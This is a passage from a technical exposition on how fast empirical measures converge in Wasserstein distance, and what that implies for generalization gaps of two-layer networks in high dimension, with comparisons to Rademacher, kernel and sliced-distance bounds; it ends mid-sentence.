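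$$W_1(P,P_n)\le\sqrt d\,\Big(2^{-J}+\sum_{j=0}^{J-1}2^{-j}\sum_{Q}|P_n(Q)-P(Q)|\Big),$$

where the inner sum runs over the $2^{d(j+1)}$ cubes $Q$ of side $2^{-(j+1)}$.

The number of sample points in a cube $Q$ has a binomial distribution, so the expected size of $P_n(Q)-P(Q)$ is at most $\sqrt{P(Q)/n}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected inner sum is at most $\sqrt{2^{d(j+1)}/n}$. Going one level finer halves the distances but multiplies the bound on this sum by $2^{d/2}$, so the level's contribution to the total bound changes by a factor of $2^{d/2-1}$.

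- For $d=1$ the factor is below 1. The coarse levels dominate, and the total is of order $n^{-1/2}$.
- For $d=2$ the factor is exactly 1. Every level costs about the same, and the roughly $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ levels add up to order $n^{-1/2}\log n$.
- For $d\ge3$ the factor is above 1 and the finest level dominates. It is best to stop when there are about as many cubes as sample points, so that $2^{-J}$ is about $n^{-1/d}$. The total is then of order $\sqrt d\,n^{-1/d}$.

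In the experiment, this construction fails at the first subdivision. Halving every side of a 30-dimensional cube produces about a billion smaller cubes, and in 250 dimensions it produces about $10^{75}$. With 4,000 points, almost all of these cubes are empty, so almost all of the mass has to leave its small cube.

### The rates and their history

For distributions on the unit cube, the expected distance is at most a constant times

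$$\sqrt d\cdot\begin{cases} n^{-1/2} & d=1,\\ (\log n/n)^{1/2} & d=2,\\ n^{-1/d} & d\ge3,\end{cases}$$

and Chewi and colleagues show that no better rate holds for all such distributions. They credit Dudley's work of 1969 with the first bounds of this kind, including the lower bound for any $n$ points.

The case $d=2$ took longer to solve, because irregularities at all scales contribute and the halving argument loses a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. Ajtai, Komlós and Tusnády found the correct rate in 1984 for points drawn uniformly from a square. Chewi and colleagues derive it for every distribution on the square with a later argument by Bobkov and Ledoux, which uses Fourier analysis to compare the two distributions frequency by frequency instead of cube by cube.

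Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure*, extended the upper bounds to distributions on the whole of $\mathbb R^d$. They divide space into shells, each with twice the radius of the one before, and apply the halving argument within each shell. Very distant points can slow the convergence, but in dimension 3 or higher the rate $n^{-1/d}$ still holds if the average of $|x|^q$ is finite for some $q>d/(d-1)$. In two dimensions their bound keeps the full factor $\log n$.

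Divol (2021), in *A short proof on the rate of convergence of the empirical measure*, proves the same three rates without the cubes, so the cubes do not cause the slow rate. He assumes that the density lies between two positive constants and joins opposite faces of the cube to remove its boundary. He then spreads each sample point into a small smooth bump and compares the resulting densities by Fourier analysis. When $d\ge3$, bumps of width about $n^{-1/d}$ make both the smoothing error and the remaining random error of order $n^{-1/d}$.

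The rate $n^{-1/d}$ describes the worst distributions. A distribution that puts weight 1/2 on each of two points has an expected distance of order $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension. Convergence can also be faster when the distribution has a low intrinsic dimension or the class of loss functions is smaller. For the uniform distribution on a cube, the rate cannot be faster than $n^{-1/d}$, by the ball argument.

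### Explicit constants

A rate gives no number until someone supplies the constant. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the Empirical Measure in Expected Wasserstein Distance*, reworked the halving proof to make the constants explicit and as small as he could. For any distribution in a Euclidean ball of diameter 1 in dimension 100, he obtains

$$\mathbb E\,W_1(P,P_n)\le 4.47\,n^{-1/100}.$$

With 20,000 points the right-hand side is 4.05. The Wasserstein distance can't exceed the diameter, which is 1, so the theorem improves on this trivial bound only when $n$ exceeds $4.47^{100}$, about $10^{65}$.

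The result depends on the norm. In the *maximum norm*, the distance between two points is their largest difference in any one coordinate, and Fournier's bound for a cube of side 1 in dimension 100 is $1.98\,n^{-1/100}$. The cube has diameter 1 in this norm, so the bound is informative only when it falls below 1, which takes about $10^{29}$ or $10^{30}$ points. The constant in his bound is close to $2^{1-2/d}$ in high dimension, so the threshold is near $2^{d-2}$ points, or about 270 million in dimension 30 and more than $10^{74}$ in dimension 250.

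A Euclidean distance is at least the maximum-norm distance and at most $\sqrt d$ times as large, so multiplying a maximum-norm bound by $\sqrt d$ gives a valid Euclidean bound. In Fournier's tables, this method gives a smaller constant than the direct Euclidean bound up to dimension 12, but in dimension 100 it gives 19.73 instead of 4.47.

An upper bound above the diameter could result from a loose proof, so Fournier compares it with a lower bound for points drawn uniformly from the ball. As $n$ grows, the true constant in dimension 100 is at least about 0.50, so 4.47 is at most nine times too large. Even with a constant of 0.50, the distance would be near half the diameter for any realistic sample, because $n^{-1/100}$ is still 0.91 at 20,000 points.

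Fournier's bounds concern the average of $W_1$ over many samples, whereas someone training a network usually has one sample. The difference is small because moving a single training point changes $W_1$ by at most the diameter of the space divided by $n$. For 4,000 points in the 250-dimensional cube from $-1$ to 1, whose diameter is 31.6, the bounded-differences inequality implies that the distance for a single sample is within 0.68 of its average with 95% confidence.

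### The distance in the 30- and 250-dimensional runs

The cube in the experiment has side 2, so every distance is twice as large as in the unit cube. The ball argument then gives the following lower bounds. For the maximum norm, the unit ball is a cube of side 2, so $\omega_d=2^d$.

| $d$ | $n$ | $W_1$ at least, Euclidean | $W_1$ at least, maximum norm | Typical Euclidean distance between two random points |
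|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,000 | 1.87 | 0.65 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 1.77 | 0.62 | 4.5 |
| 250 | 4,000 | 7.31 | 0.94 | 12.9 |
| 250 | 20,000 | 7.26 | 0.94 | 12.9 |

The last column is $\sqrt{2d/3}$, because the squared difference between two random points averages 2/3 in each coordinate. It is also an upper limit for the average of $W_1$, because one possible transport plan spreads the mass of every training point evenly over the cube, which moves it, on average, the distance between two random points. With 4,000 points in 250 dimensions, even the best-placed sample would have a $W_1$ more than half the average distance under this plan.

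A random sample is farther in $W_1$ from the uniform distribution than the best-placed sample is. In 250 dimensions, the squared distance between two random points has mean 167 and standard deviation 12.5. A distance below 10 requires a squared distance below 100, which is more than five standard deviations under the mean. A new input therefore almost never has a training point within distance 10, whether there are 4,000 points or 20,000, and $W_1$ lies between about 10 and 12.9 in both cases. A single point at the centre of the cube is within $\sqrt{250/3}\approx9.1$ of the uniform distribution, closer than 20,000 random points are, although nobody could learn either target from it.

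From dimension 30 to 250, the lower bound for 4,000 points rises by a factor of 3.9, which supports Wojtowytsch and E's remark that the distance grows with dimension. But most of the increase comes from the larger cube, whose diameter rises by a factor of 2.9 over the same range. As a share of the diameter, the lower bound rises from 17% to 23%.

The comparison between sample sizes is harder to reconcile with their explanation. Five times as much data reduces the lower bound by 5% in dimension 30 and by only 0.6% in dimension 250. But in dimension 250, increasing the sample from 4,000 to 20,000 points removed nearly all of the gap between training and test error. Such a small change in distance cannot account for this by itself. The loss of the network trained on 4,000 points may have had a much larger Lipschitz constant, but Wojtowytsch and E do not report this constant for either run.

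We can work out the Lipschitz constant of the loss for a network that outputs zero everywhere, since its loss is the square of the target. In dimension 250, the non-Barron target's largest value and steepest slope are both 17.8 and occur at the same corner, so the constant is $2\times17.8\times17.8\approx637$. Multiplying this by 7.31 gives a bound on the gap of at least 4,650. The loss never exceeds 318, and this network's actual gap is almost zero.

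For the Barron target, the same calculation gives a constant of 110 and a bound of at least 800. The bound is larger for the coordinate maxima, the non-Barron target, but this order depends on the norm. In the maximum norm, a function's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of the absolute values of its partial derivatives. The constant for the non-Barron target's loss is still 637, while the constant for the Barron target's loss rises to at least 1,600. With a distance of at least 0.94, the bounds become at least 600 for the non-Barron target and at least 1,500 for the Barron target. Both calculations are valid, so the bound does not explain why the test error should rise for the coordinate maxima in particular.

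## When the Wasserstein bound overstates the gap

The product of the Lipschitz constant and the Wasserstein distance can exceed the actual gap for two reasons. The data may occupy far fewer than $d$ dimensions, in which case the distance shrinks faster than $n^{-1/d}$. The network may also be unable to represent the Lipschitz functions whose averages differ most between the sample and the data distribution. Low-dimensional data are common in practice, but they cannot be the reason in the experiment of Wojtowytsch and E, because the inputs there fill the whole cube.

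### Data that occupy fewer dimensions

Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but only the angle of the turntable varies, so the photographs lie along a curve in a million-dimensional space. The *intrinsic dimension* of such data is the number of independent ways the data can vary, which is one here.

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, define it by counting balls. The covering number $\mathcal N_\varepsilon(S)$ of a set $S$ is the smallest number of balls of diameter $\varepsilon$ that together contain $S$. A segment of length 1 needs about $1/\varepsilon$ balls, however many dimensions surround it, and a flat square needs a multiple of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. The exponent is the dimension, and we can recover it as

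$$d_\varepsilon(S)=\frac{\log \mathcal N_\varepsilon(S)}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

for small $\varepsilon$. For a distribution, a few stray points should not count, so Weed and Bach cover only a set of mass $1-\tau$. Their *upper Wasserstein dimension* for $W_1$ is the smallest $s>2$ for which about $\varepsilon^{-s}$ balls are enough as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, when the uncovered mass may be as large as $\tau=\varepsilon^{s/(s-2)}$. For every $s$ above this dimension, they prove that

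$$\mathbb E\,W_1(P,P_n)\le C\,n^{-1/s}.$$

The proof repeats the cutting argument used for the cube, but with cells of diameter $3^{-k}$ that cover only the places where the data lie. There are then about $3^{ks}$ cells at level $k$ instead of $3^{kd}$, and the same sum gives a rate of $n^{-1/s}$. A matching lower bound holds for any $n$ points, with the lower Wasserstein dimension in place of the upper one. The two dimensions are equal for well-behaved data. For example, if the data have a density on a smooth surface of dimension 5, both are 5 even when the surface lies in a 250-dimensional space. Five times as much data then cuts the rate by 28%, compared with 0.6% for data that fill all 250 dimensions.

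The constant can still make the theorem useless at ordinary sample sizes. For a space of diameter 1 where the covering condition holds with dimension 5 at every scale, Weed and Bach's explicit constant is about 60, so the bound drops below the diameter only beyond about 800 million points.

The bound is much smaller for data in tight clusters. If the distribution lies in $m$ balls of radius $\Delta$, the expected Wasserstein distance is at most $12\sqrt{m/n}$ as long as $n\le m/(2\Delta)^2$. For ten clusters of radius 0.01, this holds for samples of up to 25,000 points, and the bound is 0.60 at 4,000 points and 0.27 at 20,000. With more data, the spread inside the clusters begins to matter, and if the clusters have full dimension, the rate eventually slows to $n^{-1/d}$. Similarly, data near a low-dimensional surface follow the fast rate until the sample is dense enough to resolve the thickness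 of the layer around the surface, which takes about 40 million points for dimension 5 and thickness 0.01.

These results concern the average of $W_1$ over samples. Dedecker, Fischer and Michel (2026), in *Concentration of the empirical measure in Wasserstein distance*, bound the probability of an unusually bad sample. They assume that $\beta(\Delta/\delta)^\alpha$ balls of radius $\delta$ cover the data, where $\Delta$ is now the diameter of the whole set, and they call $\alpha$ the covering dimension. For $\alpha>2$ they prove

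$$P\big(W_1(P,P_n)>x\big)\le e^2\exp\Big(-n\Big[\frac{x}{C\Delta}\Big]^{\alpha}\Big).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $x$ shows that, with 95% confidence, the distance is at most $C\Delta\,(5/n)^{1/\alpha}$. Fournier and Guillin had proved the same inequality with the ambient dimension $d$ in place of $\alpha$. Dedecker and colleagues did not try to optimise $C$ and give no value for it, so their theorem gives the rate in $n$ but can't be used to compute the bound for a particular sample. Their $\alpha$ depends only on where the data can lie, whereas Weed and Bach's dimension can be smaller when most of the mass lies in a simpler region.

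### Estimating the intrinsic dimension

Nobody knows the covering numbers of a real data distribution, so practitioners estimate its dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. On a surface of dimension $s$, the mass within a small radius $r$ of a point grows like $r^s$. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours, it follows that $\log(T_2/T_1)$ has mean $1/s$. The TwoNN estimator inverts this average. The maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel uses $k$ neighbours and computes, at each point,

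$$\hat s=\Big[\frac1{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{T_k}{T_j}\Big]^{-1}.$$

The second-nearest neighbour is typically 65% farther away than the nearest in two dimensions, about 3% farther in 30 dimensions and 0.4% farther in 250. In high dimensions, small distortions of the distances can therefore change the estimate a lot.

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, find that both estimators fall further below the true value as the dimension grows. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports that uneven sampling worsens this underestimation.

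Noise can instead make the dimension estimate too high. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a test of TwoNN on spheres of known dimension from 1 to 8, placed in 32-dimensional space, with 500 points and noise of scale 0.05. TwoNN overestimated the dimension by factors of about 2 to 18, and for a true dimension of 1 it returned 18.7. A rough calculation, assuming the one-dimensional sphere is a circle of radius 1, shows why. Neighbouring points among 500 are about 0.013 apart, while noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates moves a point by about 0.28. The distances between nearest neighbours then reflect the 32-dimensional noise much more than the circle.

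In the comparative evaluation, more data did not fix this, presumably because it brings the neighbours even closer together. Larger neighbourhoods are a better remedy. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes several methods that search for a range of distances over which the estimate stays roughly constant, above the noise but below the scale at which the surface curves. Most local estimators instead fix the number of neighbours, which sets the distance scale implicitly. It is therefore worth repeating an estimate with different numbers of neighbours and on subsamples of different sizes before using it in a rate. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) tests estimators on surfaces with intrinsic dimensions from 1 to 70, so a dimension like 250 is well outside the tested range.

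Dimension estimates are also unreliable for the inner layers of a network. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if the layer is Lipschitz, as nearly all common layers are. A layer with Lipschitz constant $L$ maps a ball of radius $r$ into a ball of radius $Lr$, so the output ball holds at least as much probability mass as the input ball. Yet studies commonly find that the estimated dimension rises over the early layers and falls over the later ones, so the estimates do not even track the true dimension with a constant bias. Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise for single image classes in a ResNet-34, an image classifier with 34 layers, and for three language models with about seven or eight billion parameters each.

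### The rate inside a trained network

A network may compress high-dimensional inputs into low-dimensional inner representations, and one could hope to use their smaller dimension in the Wasserstein bound. Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, do this. They split a network $F$ at layer $k$, call the output $z_k$ of that layer an embedding, and write $d_k$ for the upper Wasserstein dimension of the embeddings. For a fixed predictor and a large enough sample, their theorem has the form

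$$R(F)\le\hat R_n(F)+\bar L_k\,C_k\,n^{-1/(d_k+\epsilon)}+2M\,\mathbb E\,|y-F_k^*(z_k)|+\text{terms of order }n^{-1/2}.$$

Here $F_k^*$ is the best predictor of $y$ from $z_k$, $M$ bounds the slope of the loss, and $\bar L_k$ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the embedding. The best layer $k$ gives the final bound.

This result holds only for a fixed predictor, which weakens it considerably. For a fixed predictor with a bounded loss and independent data, Hoeffding's inequality already gives an error bar of order $n^{-1/2}$. With 4,000 points and a loss between 0 and 1, the error bar is 0.021, whereas $n^{-1/10}$, the theorem's factor for a ten-dimensional embedding, is 0.44. A loss with Lipschitz constant $\bar L_k$ on embeddings of diameter $D_k$ varies by at most $\bar L_kD_k$, and one of the theorem's $n^{-1/2}$ terms is $\bar L_kD_k$ times the usual square root. That term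 is already the size of Hoeffding's error bar, and the dimension term only adds to it. The term with $M$ does not shrink as $n$ grows, so with noisy labels the bound stays above the training error even for unlimited data.

If the $n$ points are the training points, neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the theorem applies. The layers up to $k$ were trained on those points, so the points' embeddings are not independent draws from the distribution of embeddings.

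The experiments of Yu and colleagues support some parts of the argument more than others.

- In an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, trained on handwritten digits, they varied the sample from 100 to 1,500 points. The Wasserstein distance fell roughly as a power of $n$ and rose with the estimated dimension. This supports the convergence rate but does not involve the gap.
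- For five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers on the image sets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they compared classes of images. Classes with higher-dimensional outputs had larger Wasserstein distances and larger gaps. They computed the distances between validation and test data but took the empirical risk from the training set, so the measured gap is not the one in their theorem.
- For large pretrained image and language models they had no training losses, and they used test accuracy instead of the gap. A link between dimension and accuracy could hold even if the gap played no part in it.
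- In a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 they narrowed the third layer from 100 neurons to 10. The estimated dimension fell, but an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant rose, and the gap did not fall consistently.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the ResNets that the geometry of the representation is enough to predict generalization. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that a class that is easy to recognise may produce tightly grouped outputs, which would lower the estimated dimension, the Wasserstein distance and the gap together. The narrowing experiment changes the network directly, but it affects both dimension and sensitivity, so it cannot isolate the effect of either.

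The bound becomes useful when the encoder, the part of the network up to layer $k$, was trained on other data and stays frozen while the remaining layers are trained on $n$ new examples. The $n$ embeddings are then independent. If the correct output is a Lipschitz function of the embedding, the gap is at most the Lipschitz constant of the loss times the Wasserstein distance between the training embeddings and fresh ones. This holds for every choice of the remaining layers, including one that depends on the examples, which Hoeffding's inequality does not guarantee. If the encoder was trained on the same examples, duality still bounds the gap in terms of the actual distance between training and fresh embeddings, but that distance has to be measured because rates for independent samples do not predict it.

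### A nearly worst Lipschitz function

The cube in the Wojtowytsch and E experiment has full intrinsic dimension, so any improvement there has to come from the functions. The distance from $x$ to the nearest training point,

$$g(x)=\min_{1\le i\le n}|x-x_i|,$$

has Lipschitz constant 1 and is zero on the sample, so its average over the cube is a lower bound for $W_1$. The transport plan gives the same result, because every plan has to carry the mass at $x$ to some training point, and none is closer than the nearest. Weed and Bach use this step in their own lower bound.

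In the 250-dimensional cube, the squared distances from a typical input to the training points are roughly Gaussian, with mean 167 and standard deviation 11.5. The smallest of 4,000 such values is about 126, so the nearest training point is about 11.2 away, or about 11.1 with 20,000 points. Since $W_1$ is at most 12.9, the nearest-point function reaches at least 85% of the largest possible difference in averages with either sample size. In 30 dimensions with 4,000 points, the nearest point is roughly 2.7 away and $W_1$ is at most 4.5, so the function reaches at least 60%.

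To have a loss shaped like $g$, a network would have to fit every training point and get steadily worse in every direction away from each one. A two-layer network with moderate weights cannot produce thousands of separate dips, so a bound for such networks can leave out functions like $g$.

### Rademacher complexity

*Rademacher complexity* measures how well the functions in a class can follow pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each training point, and let $\xi_i$ be $+1$ or $-1$ accordingly. The complexity of a class $\mathcal F$ on the sample is

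$$\mathrm{Rad}_n(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\xi\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i f(x_i).$$

A class with a single function has complexity zero, because the function is fixed before the tosses. The class of all lookup tables with values $+1$ and $-1$ has complexity one if the points are distinct, because some table matches all the tosses. A standard argument, symmetrization, shows that the expected largest difference between population average and sample average over the class is at most twice the complexity.

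For functions of Barron norm at most $Q$, *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* gives the bound

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n\le 2Q\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}.$$

The Barron norm here measures the inner weights $w$ by the sum of their absolute values, $|w|_1$. The proof reduces the network to a single input coordinate.

1. Since $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for $c>0$, one can rescale every neuron so that $|w|_1+|b|=1$ and move the factor into its outer weight. The outer weights then have a total size of at most $Q$.
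2. A weighted sum of neurons with total weight $Q$ correlates with the coin tosses at most $Q$ times as well as the best single neuron.
3. The outer weight can have either sign, so a neuron that correlates negatively is just as useful. This costs the factor 2.
4. Applying a function of Lipschitz constant 1, such as ReLU, cannot increase the complexity. One can therefore replace the neuron with the linear function $w\cdot x+b$.
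5. With $|w|_1\le1$, the best linear function puts all its weight on one coordinate. There are $2d$ choices of coordinate and sign, each with a correlation of typical size at most $1/\sqrt n$, and the largest of them is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2d)/n}$. (Counting the constant $b$ as a further coordinate changes $2d$ to $2(d+1)$, which makes almost no difference.)

Dimension appears only in the last step, where it is the number of candidates for a maximum, and it contributes only a logarithm. The theorem is stated for the cube with coordinates between 0 and 1, but the proof only uses the fact that coordinates have absolute value at most 1, so the theorem also holds for the cube in the experiment.

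With 4,000 points and Barron norm at most 1, the formula gives 0.09 in dimension 30 and 0.11 in dimension 250. E and Wojtowytsch use the same constant to bound the difference between sample and population averages, but the usual symmetrization argument would double the bounds to 0.18 and 0.22. The table lists their smaller values beside the lower bounds on $W_1$ from the ball argument.

| $d$ | $n$ | Barron norm at most 1: difference at most | $W_1$, maximum norm: at least | $W_1$, Euclidean norm: at least |
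|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,000 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 20,000 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.77 |
| 250 | 4,000 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 7.31 |
| 250 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 7.26 |

The maximum norm gives the fairer comparison. A neuron with $|w|_1\le1$ changes by at most 1 per unit of distance in that norm, so functions of Barron norm at most 1 are a subset of the functions that define the Wasserstein distance. In dimension 250 with 4,000 points, restricting to this subset lowers the worst case by a factor of about eight, or about four with the safer constant. The difference looks much larger in the Euclidean column because the Euclidean norm allows steeper functions.

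The dependence on sample size matters more. Going from 4,000 to 20,000 points cuts the Barron bound by 55% in both dimensions, while the lower bound on $W_1$ in dimension 250 hardly moves. With 4,000 points in 250 dimensions, the average of the nearest-point function differs between cube and sample by 11.2. By the safer version of the bound, a network needs a Barron norm of at least 50 to reproduce that difference, and with 20,000 points it needs at least 110. With more data, a network therefore needs a larger Barron norm to match this nearly worst function's gap, even though $W_1$ stays almost the same. This fits the experiment, in which five times as much data removed nearly all of the gap in dimension 250.

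The Barron bound is still too loose to certify a small gap there. Squared loss multiplies the complexity by at most $2M$, where $M$ is the largest error of the network, so the expected gap is at most

$$8MQ\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}.$$

The Barron target in dimension 250 has a Lipschitz constant of about 34 in the maximum norm, so its Barron norm is at least 34, and a network that matches it needs a Barron norm about as large. Even if the error never exceeded 1, the bound would be about 15 with 4,000 points and 7 with 20,000, although the loss starts near 1. It would drop below 1 at about 900,000 points. Fournier's bound on the Wasserstein distance in the maximum norm needed more than $10^{74}$ points in this dimension to be informative.

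Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the Barron bound could explain why training error can fall while test error does not for the coordinate maxima. Approximating this target more closely requires larger weights, so $Q$ and the gap the bound permits rise as the fit improves, whereas $Q$ can stay bounded for the Barron target. With 20,000 points, Wojtowytsch and E saw the norm grow slowly for the coordinate maxima as the risk slowly fell. They do not report the norm for the run with 4,000 points, in which the training error fell fast. A much larger norm in that run would support this explanation, while a small one would mean that the network overfit in a way the bound does not describe.

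### Other distances with a faster rate

By duality, $W_1$ is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any 1-Lipschitz function. Other classes of functions give other distances, and for some classes the distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension. The error in the average of any one fixed function shrinks at this rate, and a class keeps the rate if its functions can't be fitted too closely to the sample. This restriction also limits which differences between distributions the distance can detect.

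*Maximum mean discrepancy* uses a kernel $k(x,x')$, which measures the similarity between two inputs. It is the largest difference between a function's sample average and its expected value, over functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's function space. If $k(x,x)=1$ for every input, the expected squared discrepancy for a random sample of $n$ points is $(1-\mathbb E\,k(X,X'))/n$, where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws. The discrepancy is therefore typically at most $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.016 with 4,000 points.

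The choice of kernel determines which functions the discrepancy covers. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 in the 250-dimensional cube, two random points have a similarity near $e^{-83}$. Nearly all pairs of points are then about equally dissimilar, so the discrepancy can hardly distinguish one spread-out distribution from another. With a very wide kernel, it mainly compares means and other coarse features. A kernel built from ReLU neurons is closer to the networks, but each such kernel fixes the distribution of the inner weights in advance. The paper on Barron spaces proves that the Barron functions are the union of these kernel classes over all such distributions. A discrepancy for one kernel therefore covers random feature models, whose inner weights stay at their starting values, but not a network that adapts its inner weights to chance features of the sample.

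*Negative Sobolev norms* compare averages over functions whose derivatives up to some order $\alpha$ have limited size. Iyer and Venkatraman (2025), in *Convergence of Empirical Measures for I.I.D. Samples in $W^{-\alpha,p}$*, prove the $n^{-1/2}$ rate with a constant that depends on dimension. In the simplest version, which measures derivatives by their mean square, the result for the sample itself requires $\alpha>d/2$, or more than 125 derivatives in dimension 250. A ReLU network has kinks, so its loss falls outside this class. For smaller $\alpha$, they first blur each sample point with a small Gaussian, which adds an error. They expect any rate without dimension in the exponent to require distances that discount fine detail. A network that overfits individual training points differs from a good predictor in that fine detail.

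The *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects both distributions onto a line, computes the one-dimensional $W_1$ and averages over all directions. Every projection is one-dimensional, so the convergence rate is $n^{-1/2}$. Wang (2026), in *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures*, notes that in finitely many dimensions this distance tends to zero exactly when $W_1$ does, though it can do so much faster. This equivalence fails in infinitely many dimensions. Wang constructs single points that move ever farther from the origin, each along a new axis, while their sliced distance to the origin tends to zero, because an average direction has only a small component along any one axis.

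Training can turn a neuron towards a direction in which the sample happens to look unusual. The *max-sliced* distance accounts for this by taking the worst direction instead of the average. It suits two-layer networks well because each neuron depends on the input only through $w_i\cdot x$. The average output of a network therefore differs between sample and population by at most the max-sliced distance times the mean of $|a_i|\,|w_i|$. The known general bound on this distance still shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors, but its constant grows in proportion to $d$. The squared loss also contains products of neurons that point in different directions, which no single projection captures.

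### Robust optimization

Research on robust optimization met the same slow rate and found a way around it. *Wasserstein robust optimization* chooses the model with the smallest worst-case loss over all distributions within distance $\rho$ of the empirical measure:

$$\min_f\ \sup_{W_1(P',P_n)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{P'}\,\ell_f .$$

If the loss $\ell_f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then by duality the worst-case expected loss within a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around the training data is at most the training loss plus $\rho L$. Minimising the worst case with a large $\rho$ therefore favours models whose loss varies little, and setting $\rho = 0$ gives ordinary training.

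*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) describes how the recommended radius became smaller. Esfahani and Kuhn chose $\rho$ large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high probability. The worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the true loss for every model at once, but for $d>2$ the radius has to be of order $n^{-1/d}$. Blanchet and colleagues required only that the ball contain some distribution whose best model is also the best for the true distribution, and a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$ achieves this. They proved it for a fixed dimension as $n$ tends to infinity, so their result does not settle what happens with 4,000 points in 250 dimensions. Other researchers obtained the rate for finite samples in special cases such as linear regression and classification.

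Gao proved a finite-sample guarantee for general losses, under conditions on the data and the class of models. If the radius is of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms, then with high probability the worst-case loss plus a remainder of order $1/n$ exceeds the true loss for all models in the class at once. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) removed the remainder for general classes of models and extended the guarantee to some distribution shifts between training and testing.

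With 4,000 points in 250 dimensions, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.97 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.016. The true distribution lies far outside a ball of the smaller radius, but the guarantee still holds as long as the worst-case loss over the ball exceeds the true loss for the models under consideration. Gao's proof uses a form of Rademacher complexity for losses with limited variation, so the guarantee at the smaller radius covers only a chosen class of models, not every Lipschitz function. For a neural network, the constants in front of $n^{-1/2}$ again depend on how large a class of functions its weights can represent.

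## Slow learning that looks like overfitting

In high dimension, test error can be high even when training error is almost as high. In the main experiment, with 20,000 points in 250 dimensions, the network learned the coordinate maxima slowly, and its training error stayed about as high as its test error. Someone who plots only the test error could mistake this slow learning for overfitting. Wojtowytsch and E prove that for some targets the population risk must fall this slowly, however many neurons and training points there are.

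### The theorem

The theorem concerns *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent for very small steps. The inputs are uniform on the unit cube, the loss is half the squared error, and the activation is Lipschitz, as ReLU is. The parameters $\theta_i=(a_i,w_i,b_i)$ of each neuron move according to

$$\dot\theta_i=-m\,\nabla_{\theta_i}R .$$

The factor $m$ cancels the $1/m$ in front of the network, so a neuron's speed does not depend on the width. Then there is a target with Lipschitz constant at most 1 and values between $-1$ and 1 for which the population risk $R(t)$ satisfies

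$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,t^{\gamma}R(t)=\infty\qquad\text{for every }\gamma>\frac{4}{d-2}.$$

Roughly, the population risk cannot fall faster than $t^{-4/(d-2)}$. For every $n$, this also holds if the flow instead minimises the empirical risk on $n$ random points. The theorem puts no lower limit on the training error, so it does not conflict with the run on 4,000 points, in which the training error fell quickly.

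Wojtowytsch and E state the general version for a "Wasserstein gradient flow", which concerns the distribution of the weights and should not be confused with the Wasserstein distance between sample and data. Each neuron is a point in the space of its $d+2$ parameters and carries mass $1/m$. The flow moves this cloud of points in the direction of steepest descent, where a root-mean-square version of the transport distance measures how far the cloud has moved. Wojtowytsch (2020) explains in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* that the neurons obey the equation above exactly when their distribution follows the Wasserstein gradient flow. This description is useful because it also covers infinitely wide networks, whose weights form a continuous distribution.

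### Why the weights grow slowly

The proof first limits how fast the weights can grow. Let $N$ be the average of $a_i^2+|w_i|^2+b_i^2$ over the neurons. By the chain rule,

$$-\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m|\dot\theta_i|^2 ,$$

so the neurons can move fast only while the risk falls fast. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the growth of $N$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sqrt{N}\le\sqrt{-\frac{dR}{dt}} .$$

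Integrating from time $T$ to time $t$ and using Cauchy–Schwarz once more gives

$$\sqrt{N(t)}\le\sqrt{N(T)}+\sqrt{(t-T)\,\big(R(T)-R(t)\big)} .$$

Setting $T=0$ gives $N(t)\le 2\,(N(0)+R(0)\,t)$, so the squared weights grow at most linearly. Wojtowytsch sharpens this by showing that $N(t)/t$ tends to zero. The risk never increases and cannot drop below zero, so it converges. For any $\varepsilon>0$, there is therefore a time $T$ after which the risk falls by less than $\varepsilon$ in total, and so $N(t)/t$ is below $2\varepsilon$ for all large enough $t$.

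Here $R$ is whichever risk the training minimises, and neither $n$ nor $m$ appears in the bound. With the starting weights that Wojtowytsch and E used, $N(0)$ is about 3. If the loss is half the mean squared error, it starts near 0.5, so $N(t)$ is at most about $6+t$.

The second step bounds the Barron norm in terms of $N$. For a single neuron,

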